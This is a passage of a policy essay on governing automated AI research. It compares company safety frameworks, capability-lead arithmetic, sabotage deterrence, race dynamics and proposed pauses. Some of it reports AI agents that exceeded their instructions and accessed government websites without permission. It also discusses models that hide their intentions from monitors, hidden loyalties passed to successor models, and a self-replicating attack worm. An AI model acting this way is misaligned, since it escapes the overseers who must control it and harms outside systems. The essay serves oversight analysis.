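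The merger also improved Google's framework by giving misalignment a firmer place in it. The 2025 chapter had no criteria for deciding whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Under the 2026 version, once a model reaches the stealth level, Google DeepMind periodically assesses the risk of misalignment and must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model or putting it to high-risk use inside the company.

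However, the merged version has a gap where the second level of instrumental reasoning used to be. A model might be able to hide its intentions even from people who read its reasoning, but be no better than its predecessors at AI research. In 2025 such a model would have reached the second level, though Google had no safeguards ready for that level. Now it would reach only the stealth level, which Google associates with significant rather than severe harm. Google's periodic assessments could still lead to stronger safeguards. But Google gives no evidence for the design's assumption that misalignment becomes severe at about the point where models become very good at research.

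The remaining stealth level is also hard to apply. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the level's definition "notably vague" because Google doesn't explain which tests would show that a model has reached it. This weakens the duplication objection's second claim, that tests for misalignment are good enough to rely on alone. Research ability and pace are also hard to measure, but a model has less opportunity to hide a doubled rate of progress than to hide its aims.

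Google avoided a larger gap by keeping different conditions for the two kinds of threshold. At the stealth level, it can accept a model without reducing the risk further if the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies needed for significant harm through misalignment. The research thresholds have no such exception, and a model's tendencies are only one of the factors Google considers there. This difference matters most when systems are aligned and progress is fast. If Google had merged the thresholds as well as the chapters and kept the exception, it could have accepted an aligned model that made research five times faster without further safeguards.

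OpenAI has the opposite weakness. Its self-improvement category covers fast progress whether or not the models are aligned, but nothing on its main list addresses a misaligned model that leaves the pace of progress unchanged. The document it wrote for regulators partly fills this gap with tests for loss of control that cover deception and independence. OpenAI's intensive monitoring of Astra could also catch sabotage, but OpenAI introduced it because of Astra's hacking ability. A misaligned model that was less skilled at hacking might not trigger the same monitoring.

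On balance, developers should share safeguards, staff and evidence between the two risks but keep a separate threshold for each. Anthropic's present design comes closest to this, and Google's is close in practice because it merged the chapters but kept the tests separate. A second threshold adds fairly little work for a company that already collects the evidence, and leaving one out could do very great harm if the danger turns out to be in the part that nobody is testing.

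The duplication objection often leads people to answer a question about speed with evidence about alignment. A company might say that it can safely automate its research because its latest model did well on alignment tests. Even if the results are right, they don't show whether the company's security is ready or what its leaders would do with a large lead. People can just as easily make the reverse mistake and treat a report that a model is below the research threshold as evidence that it isn't misaligned. Anthropic checked Opus 4.6 for misalignment even though it had reported that the model was below the threshold.

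## Whether a sudden lead would be destabilising

An aligned AI system does what its owner wants, which may be what the owner's rivals fear. Anthropic warns that fast progress in a few key fields could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". Google DeepMind's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) refers to models that could accelerate AI research "to potentially destabilizing levels", but doesn't explain what they would destabilise.

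The argument is that automated research could turn a small capability lead into a very large one, and that someone would do something terrible because of it. A capability lead is how far the most advanced developer or state is ahead of the next, measured here in baseline months.

### How three months become 27

Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival. It automates its research and runs at five times the baseline pace for six months, while the rival stays at baseline. The lead grows by four baseline months every calendar month:

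3 + (5 − 1) × 6 = 27 baseline months

If the rival also automates and reaches three times the baseline pace, the lead after six months is 3 + (5 − 3) × 6 = 15 months. Automating first matters much more in this example than starting ahead. A developer that started three months behind but ran at five times the baseline pace, against a rival still at baseline, would be 21 months ahead after the same six months.

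Rivals can also copy the leader by reading published research, hiring its staff, stealing its model weights, or using distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Limits on computing power can slow either side. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| What happens during the six months | Final lead in baseline months |
|---|---|
| The leader runs at five times baseline and the rival at baseline | 27 |
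| The rival runs at three times baseline | 15 |
| The rival reproduces each of the leader's advances three months later | 15 |
| A shortage of computing power cuts the leader to twice baseline after three months | 18 |
| The rival steals the leader's best model after three months but lacks the chips to go faster than baseline | 12 |
| The rival steals the same model and has enough chips to run at three times baseline | 6 |

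Distillation works only on models that a rival can query, so a leader that kept its best models private would lose less of its lead through distillation. How long the leader could keep up the fivefold pace depends partly on whether advances in AI speed up further advances.

Calendar time is a misleading measure of a lead when progress is speeding up. In the table's second row, the rival finishes the six months at the point the leader had reached three months earlier. People would still call it three months behind, although the gap had grown from three baseline months to 15.

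### How large today's leads are

The best public proprietary models have had short leads over open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Raschka (2026) measured these leads in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The major open-weight releases Raschka lists since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind at launch.

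If the frontier has been moving at 1.4 times its earlier pace, as METR estimated for all developers together, 93 days is equivalent to a little over four months of progress at the earlier pace. At Anthropic's estimated pace of 1.9 times, it is equivalent to nearly six. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. This is a serious gap in the evidence because a company could automate its research with a model it never releases.

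The gap between American and Chinese models looks smaller still in percentage terms. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated it at 6%, down from 9% a month earlier, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. Such figures are hard to interpret, because a model that scores 94% on a test fails twice as often as one that scores 97%. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) also warns against using one set of benchmarks to compare models from different years, because every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made.

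The United States is much further ahead in computing power. Epoch AI found that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker. This component limits how many AI chips Huawei can make. Nvidia also gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which implies that its 2026 output provides roughly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei's. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11-fold by 2028 but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte to grow to ninefold, so Nvidia's output would still provide about 100 times as much computing power.

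Those figures compare two companies' output, but Chinese developers can also use foreign chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. American export policy could therefore change the gap quickly. Without such exports, a Chinese developer that stole an automated researcher might be unable to run enough copies to keep up, as in the fifth row of the table. An American rival with plenty of chips would be closer to the sixth row.

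A benchmark measures what a model can do on a test, while military and political power also depends on how many copies a country can run, whether its armed forces and companies use them well, and what its rivals can do in return. A nuclear-armed state that was 27 baseline months behind could still destroy the leader's cities. Influence can also go to whoever has the most users, and *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that the frontier models America has bet on could be losing ground to cheaper open ones. Anyone who infers "dominance" from a percentage or a number of months should be able to name something the leader could now force its rival to do.

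### Striking first

War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so two rational governments should normally prefer a deal. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), argued that they may still fight if one of them can't commit to keeping the deal. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), explained why this problem is most dangerous when power shifts far and fast. When a state is about to become much stronger, its rival knows that the state will want to break its promises after the shift.

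Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100 this year and 100 next year. If they fight, each loses 10 and the winner takes everything from then on. One state is declining, with a 60% chance of winning a war now but only 10% next year.

1. If it fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110.
2. If it waits, fighting next year will be worth 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0, so the rising state will have no reason to offer it anything.
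3. Even if the rising state gives it everything this year, peace is worth only 100, so it attacks.

Both states would do better than by fighting if the rising state gave up all of this year's 100 and 20 of next year's. The declining state would then get 120 and the rising state 80, compared with 110 and 70 from war. But nothing would make the rising state hand over the 20 once it was stronger. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 30%, it could get that 20 by threatening to fight, and the two states would avoid war.

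Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that automated AI research could cause the dangerous kind of shift. They are defending *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang earlier that year. *Superintelligence Strategy* assumes that a state with sole access to superintelligence could soon build weapons that overwhelm its rivals, perhaps even their nuclear deterrents. It also assumes that those rivals would see this coming, would not trust any promise of restraint, and could act to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centres are hard to put underground and that most AI companies have lax security.

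"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that states will probably threaten to sabotage any project that comes too close to dominance in AI, and it proposes a way to make those threats more predictable. Under this arrangement, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would start with limited disruption and use heavier attacks only if a rival carried on. The hope is that it would hold for some years, until states could verify what others were building.

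*Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent the development of advanced AI, doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. A developer can restart training from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. The lead calculation supports this doubt. To eliminate the 27-month lead, a saboteur would have to shut the project down completely for 5.4 of the six months, because each month of shutdown would reduce the lead by five baseline months. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also finds it implausible that deterrence would halt AI progress permanently.

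Other critics doubt that a rival would know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would struggle to observe each other's progress reliably. Wildeford adds in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nobody has agreed where the limits are. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could estimate the company's pace only roughly. A foreign intelligence agency would usually have less information, although any government could read the November filing that Zinner quotes.

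These are good reasons to doubt that MAIM would keep the peace, but they don't show that a sudden lead would be harmless. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility could make states attack too early or by mistake, and they attribute that danger to the race itself. They are right on this narrower point, because a government that can't tell whether its rival is moving at two or five times the baseline pace has more reason to assume the worst.

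Better security could make this problem worse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says mutual sabotage requires projects to be secure enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but open enough for states to watch and disrupt each other. Anthropic recommends security that even top-tier states could not reliably defeat. That would make theft much harder, but it would also preserve the leader's full 27-month lead and remove a rival's milder ways of shortening it. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very hard to sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

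Some objections do apply to the claim that a sudden lead causes war. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that economic shifts in power as large and fast as the theory needs are exceedingly rare. That record is reassuring about ordinary growth, but it is weaker evidence about automated research, which has no close precedent. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state wouldn't limit its own future strength to calm its rival, as states have done by creating demilitarised zones and abandoning weapons programmes. In the example, the rising state could accept a limit that left the declining state with a 30% chance of winning. A limit on AI research would be harder to check than a demilitarised zone, but data centres are visible.

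The choice between war and peace also depends on how much damage fighting would do. If war did more than 20 worth of damage to each side in the example, the declining state would accept this year's 100 and keep the peace, however weak it expected to become. Nuclear war would do vastly more damage than that. But a cyberattack on a data centre would involve much smaller losses than a war, so a sudden lead seems considerably more likely to provoke sabotage than open conflict. The danger of war would then come mainly from how the leading state responded to the sabotage.

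### Cutting safety to keep up

A rival that can't stop the leader may try to catch up by doing less safety work. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied this in a 2013 model of an AI race. Each team decides how much safety work to do, and doing less makes the team faster. The fastest team wins, and the chance that its AI causes no disaster equals the share of the safety work it did.

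Suppose that skipping all safety work saves 12 baseline months, the leader is three months ahead, and both teams know it. If the leader does 40% of the safety work, the rival can overtake by doing just under 15%. A rival that considers losing as bad as disaster will do so. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety work to 25%. The rival would then have to skip all safety work to win, which would make disaster certain. So the leader wins, with a 75% chance of disaster.

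A larger lead and less hostility both make the result safer. In the table, hostility is 1 if a team thinks losing is as bad as disaster, and 0.5 if it values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own.

| Lead in baseline months | Chance of disaster at hostility 1 | At hostility 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 50% |
| 6 | 50% | 0% |
| 12 or more | 0% | 0% |

On this model, a developer with a secure 27-month lead would have time to do all its safety work. The danger comes earlier, while several developers are close together and each thinks it could pull far ahead. At five times the baseline pace, delaying one month for testing means giving up what would be five months of progress at the baseline pace, so developers become more tempted to skip testing when it matters most.

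The percentages are much too exact to apply to real companies. The model also assumes there is one winner and that safety work only slows a team down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) disputes the second assumption. Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that other companies became much more interested in a practice after losing a few job candidates over it. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works best for the leading company.

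Amodei has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though he also says that a commercial race to the bottom is very real and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Pachocki's view that OpenAI must pursue self-improvement to stay at the frontier supports the pessimistic side. This route to harm needs the fewest new assumptions of the three considered here, because the companies are already racing.

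Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger can increase when teams know more about each other's progress, but Hendrycks and Khoja want more transparency between states. Both could be right, since an inspection might reassure a rival's generals but also show its engineers how much testing they would have to skip to win.

### Seizing power from inside

Someone inside the leading organisation could misuse its lead. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could let a small group take over a government, because the group would no longer need many soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate. They identified three dangers: AI workforces that obey only the head of an organisation, hidden loyalties trained into AI systems, and a few people having sole access to the most useful capabilities.

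Automated research would increase these dangers partly by reducing the number of people who could object. Suppose each person on a project has an independent 1% chance of discovering and exposing a plot. Exposure is almost certain with 1,000 researchers, but the chance falls to about 10% if the project has only ten people supervising AI systems. Someone could also hide a loyalty in one model, which could then pass it on to the successors it trains.

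Anthropic recommends that developers who reach the research threshold show that even malicious insiders with the greatest access couldn't use AI to cause a catastrophe. For Anthropic as for other developers, this would probably mean restricting what everyone can do, including the chief executive. Anthropic also plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI check the logs for worrying behaviour by people or models. This could replace some of the missing witnesses, if the AI doing the checking has no hidden loyalty itself.

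The argument still needs an account of how control of AI systems would become control of a country. A company has no army, and it depends on other people for electricity, chips and buildings. If other companies' models were only three months behind, the government could use them to investigate the company. A head of government who already commanded the armed forces would face fewer of these obstacles. A large lead makes a coup easier by leaving the defenders with weaker models, but exclusive control over the systems matters more. A coup could therefore become easier even if automation never sped up AI progress.

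### What a careful leader could do with the time

A large lead could also make people safer if the leading developer used it to slow down. A developer ahead by 27 months of progress at the baseline rate could pause for 27 months before a rival working at that rate caught up. If the rival sped up to five times the baseline rate, the pause could last only 5.4 months, and if the rival stole the leader's best model, the leader would have no time to pause. Amodei says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He also argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, which would limit how much of a lead he thought it safe to give up.

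A long pause would best answer the race argument, because the leader could finish its testing without losing. It would do less to prevent a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Russia would not be reassured by American promises that superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes. A careful leader would have the same trouble proving that it was careful, and a careful company might not stay that way after a change of management or a government takeover.

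The opposite reply is that no lead will last long enough to matter. Raschka's figures support this for public models, since open-weight models have matched even the best of them within about six months. If that continued, a first strike would gain little and a coup would be harder to carry out. But fast copying would also keep developers closely matched, which in the race model leaves them the least room for safety work.

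## Choosing precautions that answer the stated danger

Strong security keeps others from stealing an automated researcher, but the company that developed it can still run it at full speed. Whether a precaution helps therefore depends on which of the four reasons for concern it addresses.

| Reason for concern | What would address it | Closest requirement in the frameworks | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
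| Oversight falls behind | Holding back the next step until tests and reviews are complete, or making reviews faster | OpenAI's halt at Critical; outside review of some Anthropic risk reports | Any limit on pace below OpenAI's Critical level |
| Other dangers come sooner | Guarding model weights, preparing misuse safeguards early, giving defenders a head start | Google's security levels 3 and 4; OpenAI's security controls at High | Public defences, which no company can build alone |
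| Control may be lost | Containment, monitoring, evidence of alignment, and people who can stop the work | Google's safety case before high-risk internal use; Anthropic's logs and alignment assessments | At Google, a requirement that covers further development |
| The balance of power shifts | Limits on insiders, and ways for rivals to check what a leader is doing | Anthropic's monitoring of insiders | Anything that would reassure a rival state |

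All three companies rely heavily on security, which fits the second row best and does almost nothing for the first. Security can make the fourth row worse, because a leader keeps its whole lead if nobody can steal from it.

People often accept one strong safeguard as an answer to all four reasons. The sign of this mistake is concluding that research automation can go ahead because the weights are secure, without saying which danger that security reduces.

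### What the frameworks require

OpenAI's framework comes closest to limiting speed. At the High capability level for self-improvement, it mainly requires security controls. At the Critical level, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also requires working safeguards during development at that level, so a written plan wouldn't be enough for long.

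The halt could come late, though. One sign of the Critical level is progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have made as much progress as 15 months would bring at the 2024 pace before that sign was clear. A superhuman research agent could trigger the halt sooner. Without such an agent, a company moving at three times the 2024 pace would face only the security requirement.

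Google's main argument is about theft, and its precautions address that danger. At security level 3, Google suggests measures that stop any one person from accessing the model weights on their own. Level 4 adds isolation of the weights and better protection for data centres. Development can continue before deployment safeguards such as monitoring are in place, but high-risk internal use must wait for them. That requirement covers automating Google's own research only if Google counts it as high-risk.

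Google also allows itself to use security weaker than level 4 if it at least matches the security protecting other models with similar capabilities. If every developer used this exception, they could all stay at a low level. Google has a fair reason for it, since protecting one company's model achieves little if thieves can steal an equally good one from another company, and it emphasises that the whole field must adopt level 4.

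Anthropic's two lists differ in content as well as in whom they apply to. Anthropic recommends that the industry provide a strong argument that even teams backed by top-tier states couldn't use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. Its plan for itself is to complete ambitious security research projects, which might fail. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic used to present some of these recommendations as its own commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written in a personal capacity, counters that the old commitments were never as binding as they looked, because Anthropic could always revise them.

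Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning ones that cross its threshold for automated research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is careful, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

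That leaves out a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its promises don't cover, but it doesn't commit to doing so. The best public models are only about three months ahead of the best open-weight ones, so a close race may well be the case that matters, and it is also when developers are most tempted to cut safety work. Anthropic's defence is that pausing alone could leave the careless rival in front. If that is right, a remedy has to come from outside the company, and Anthropic thinks third parties should probably decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

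Some internal checks would still apply. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because rivals are no safer, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report. An outside reviewer must examine any heavily redacted report on a highly capable model, and neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic. These rules make a bad decision harder to hide, but they don't slow AI research.

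### How the companies began to slow down

In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* said the whole field might need to slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement. By July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that the signatories included chief scientists and cofounders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

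The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They reasoned that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world has no means of coordinating a slowdown. Clark calls this a collective action problem.

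A few weeks later, in August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It had already stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many workloads were still on hold when the two weeks ended.

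When OpenAI restarted work, it gave safety and alignment research priority in moving to the new secure systems. That order may matter more than the length of the pause. Even a short pause in capability research narrows its lead over safety research if safety research continues, while pausing both mostly postpones the problem.

OpenAI also changed how it responds when a model misbehaves. The monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that staff then have another 30 minutes to show the alarm is false before they must pause the run. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Most of the remaining delay comes from noticing the problem and deciding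 what to do.

OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping both training and testing of its most capable models. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, sometimes by accessing government websites without permission. The company also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour. Frontier training resumed without live internet access.

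The two pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can stop, at least briefly. That weakens the assumption that developers will always keep building without waiting for safeguards. But hacking ability and misbehaving agents prompted these pauses, and both are easy to notice. A company's research can double in speed without any incident that would prompt a pause.

Altman wanted other companies to join in. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that at a staff meeting in September he discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, and adds that agreement might be difficult. Pachocki was more optimistic and expected companies to slow down voluntarily, according to The Star's *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI* (2026).

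Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed a legal version in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. The plan also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training.

On 30 November, OpenAI called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*, which presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI doesn't say where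 the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if choosing among eight equally likely options. Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but a company could make a model much better at using tools or running experiments without improving its score. A limit based on perplexity alone might therefore miss the abilities that matter most for automating research.

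The two November proposals also limit different things. Amodei's wait slows the move from one model to the next, while OpenAI's limits cap how far models can advance before there is more proof of safety. A developer could obey OpenAI's rule and still advance to the cap at five times the normal pace.

### Deciding when a limit should apply

Any limit needs a trigger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* finds broad agreement that self-improvement is a significant security risk, but no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. The institute, a US nonprofit, expects self-improvement to build up gradually rather than arrive in one breakthrough, so there may never be an obvious point at which to stop.

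Jackson addresses this for the institute in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asking how to tell routine AI development from true self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Looking at configurations makes sense because the same model might be fairly harmless as a coding assistant but much more dangerous if it also chooses the experiments, trains its successor and grades the result.

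Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), a Chinese proposal from July, applies a similar idea in detail. It criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for regulating by capability and catastrophic risk without breaking the self-improvement loop into its parts, and it sets out five tiers.

| What the AI does | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|
| Ordinary help with research | No additional limits |
| Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolated systems and saved logs |
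| Proposes hypotheses and changes a model's structure | Limited resources and permissions, compulsory outside tests |
| Does most of the research and development | A special licence and continuous audits |
| Improves itself in a complete loop | In principle, no unsupervised development; international assessment of every experiment |

Huxiu also proposes that the same system should never control every stage of the loop, and that people should approve every major change. These measures address the worry about control better than weight security does, because they deal directly with AI systems shaping their successors. They address the worry about pace less well, because a company could keep a person at every stage and still triple the speed of its research.

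The boundaries would be hard to apply. OpenAI's automated research intern carries out well-defined tasks but needs frequent help, which probably puts it around the second or third tier. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but coding isn't most of research, so whether Anthropic has reached the fourth tier depends on how a regulator measures "most". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, describes a more modest starting point from OpenAI, which suggests common standards for measuring how much autonomous research happens inside a company, deciding which automated processes need immediate human review, and reporting incidents. Regulators would need measurements like these before they could enforce any tiers.

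### What could happen in 60 to 90 days

Amodei's wait is the most specific of the proposals, so it is possible to compare it with how long similar work has taken.

| Work | Experience so far | Within 60 days? | Within 90 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first round of tighter containment and monitoring | Two weeks at OpenAI in August, with many workloads still on hold afterwards | Yes | Yes |
| Outside comments on a finished risk report | 30 days under Anthropic's policy | Yes | Yes |
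| An independent assessment of a company's pace of research | 11 weeks for METR at Anthropic | No | Just |
| Thorough capability tests with improved methods | Anthropic abandoned a three-month cycle as too hurried | Unlikely | Doubtful |
| Security against the most capable states | No developer is known to have it | No | No |
| A new law | About nine months for California's SB 53 | No | No |

A waiting period also has to leave time for repairs. If reviewers need 30 days, a 60-day wait leaves the developer 30 days to fix the problems they find, and a 90-day wait leaves 60. If the assessment takes 11 weeks, a 90-day wait leaves 13 days.

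A 90-day wait could not produce security against states. The page *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* summarises Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy, which include RAND's judgement that such security is "currently not possible" and will need help from the national security community. Ninety days would also not give researchers a theory of how models' values generalise. By the earlier estimates for research at double the normal pace, the wait would cover the gap for alignment, but only the smallest estimated gap for security and none of the estimated gaps for law-making.

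The wait would slow research less than its length suggests, because the developer could presumably keep using its previous model. The table shows how many calendar months the next step in capability would take if it needs 12 baseline months of progress.

| Pace with the previous model | Pace with the new model | No wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times baseline | 2 times | 6.0 months | 6.5 | 6.8 |
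| 2 times | 5 times | 2.4 months | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| 5 times | 10 times | 1.2 months | 2.2 | 2.4 |

In the first row, which is closest to today's pace, a 90-day wait delays the next model by only about three weeks. In the second, it cuts the average pace from five times baseline to a little under three. The rule therefore slows research little now and would slow it much more if research sped up a lot, as a precaution against acceleration should.

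The fixed wait would stop working well in the third row, because the previous model would finish the next step before the 90 days were over and new models would arrive faster than reviewers could clear them. A developer could also try to avoid the wait by taking many steps, each too small to count as "much stronger". A minimum wait of 60 days, ending only when reviewers had the evidence they needed, would deal with the first problem better than a fixed term. Reviewers could then hold up a company indefinitely, so the law would need to allow appeals.

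The wait addresses the worry about oversight well and the worry about control partly, because people could study a new model before it influenced its successor. It does little about theft, because the weights already exist during the wait and a thief wouldn't wait before using them.

### What delay would cost

Slower research delays benefits as well as dangers. OpenAI cites scientific discovery, treatments for diseases and defence against hackers as benefits, and considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI. The strongest form of this objection to slowing down is in Bostrom's paper on timing, which counts the people who die before superintelligence could help them.

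At 170,000 deaths a day, roughly 15 million people, or about 0.2% of everyone alive, would die during a 90-day wait. Even if superintelligence would have given all of them very long lives and the wait delayed it by the full 90 days, the wait would be worthwhile for people now alive if it reduced the chance that superintelligence kills everyone by about 0.2 percentage points. Ten such waits would together have to reduce that chance by nearly two points.

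Those assumptions favour speed, because the wait would delay the next model by less than 90 days if research continued. The wait also restricts only one use of a new model and needn't keep that model from doctors or security teams. The objection is therefore fairly weak against one short wait that people use well, but much stronger against a pause of many years or a wait in which nobody does useful safety work.

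Losing ground to less careful rivals is a more serious drawback. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". If a leader stopped for three months while a rival moved at double the baseline pace, the rival would gain six baseline months. That would erase a lead like the one the best public models have over open-weight ones, because three calendar months at Anthropic's recent pace bring nearly six baseline months of progress. If the leader kept working at 1.5 times baseline with its previous model, the rival would gain only 1.5 baseline months. A law that applied to both would prevent even that loss.

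American law wouldn't bind a Chinese developer, and a treaty would need ways to check how each side was using its models. The United States' advantage in computing power gives it some room to wait briefly, though export policy could shrink that advantage. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) uses game theory to examine how one party should decide whether to start self-improvement when another faces the same choice, but argues that there isn't yet a clear framework even for predicting the likely outcomes. That should make people cautious about claims that waiting would certainly let a rival win or that it would have no downside.

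David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects that Amodei's plan is "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December, meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic proposed the plan in the same month as its stock-market debut. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) also describes the intelligence explosion as one of the promises of the AI boom, so a company that warns about its own power is advertising it too.

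Whether the rules would favour incumbents depends on how much they cost to follow. METR's assessment took about two and a half staff 11 weeks, which is a trivial expense for anyone who can afford to train a frontier model. OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, so a smaller developer would need less. But much of the cost of security against states is fixed, so a newcomer might not be able to afford it.

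The wait would give companies behind the frontier time to catch up, but it would also hold back a newcomer that had just overtaken everyone. A rule based on what a model can do is less open to capture than one based on a list of approved companies, and Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. OpenAI's proposed standards go further to meet the objection. Constantin reports that they would involve no licences or compulsory reviews before release and shouldn't favour particular companies. But if governments added nothing to them, a careless developer could ignore them. Sacks's objection is a good reason to have people outside the companies write the rules, but not to go without rules.

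An alternative to controlling the pace of AI research is to make society more resilient, which Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call the most neglected defence against AI risks. This would include faster software repairs, better detection of new diseases and institutions that can adapt quickly. Resilience works no matter who builds the dangerous model, so it doesn't depend on trusting a rival or measuring its research.

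Clark describes a prototype computer worm that uses an open-weight model from 2025, running on graphics processors it has taken over, to plan attacks on other machines. It found vulnerabilities about 80% of the time, exploited those 53% of the time and then copied itself 88% of the time, so a full attack succeeded in about 37% of cases. A pause at Anthropic or OpenAI could not withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, but repairing the vulnerable machines would help against this worm and many others.

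If the worry is that other dangers will arrive sooner, resilience is a better precaution than any wait. It is less useful against an AI system that has quietly corrupted its successor, or a leader who plans to use an obedient AI system to seize power. It is also slow to build, since hospitals and governments have to replace old systems and train people, and 90 days would barely be enough time to award the contracts. A government that wants to rely on resilience therefore has a reason to support some pacing too. If it imposes a wait without paying for defences, it will face the same engineered pathogens a few weeks later.
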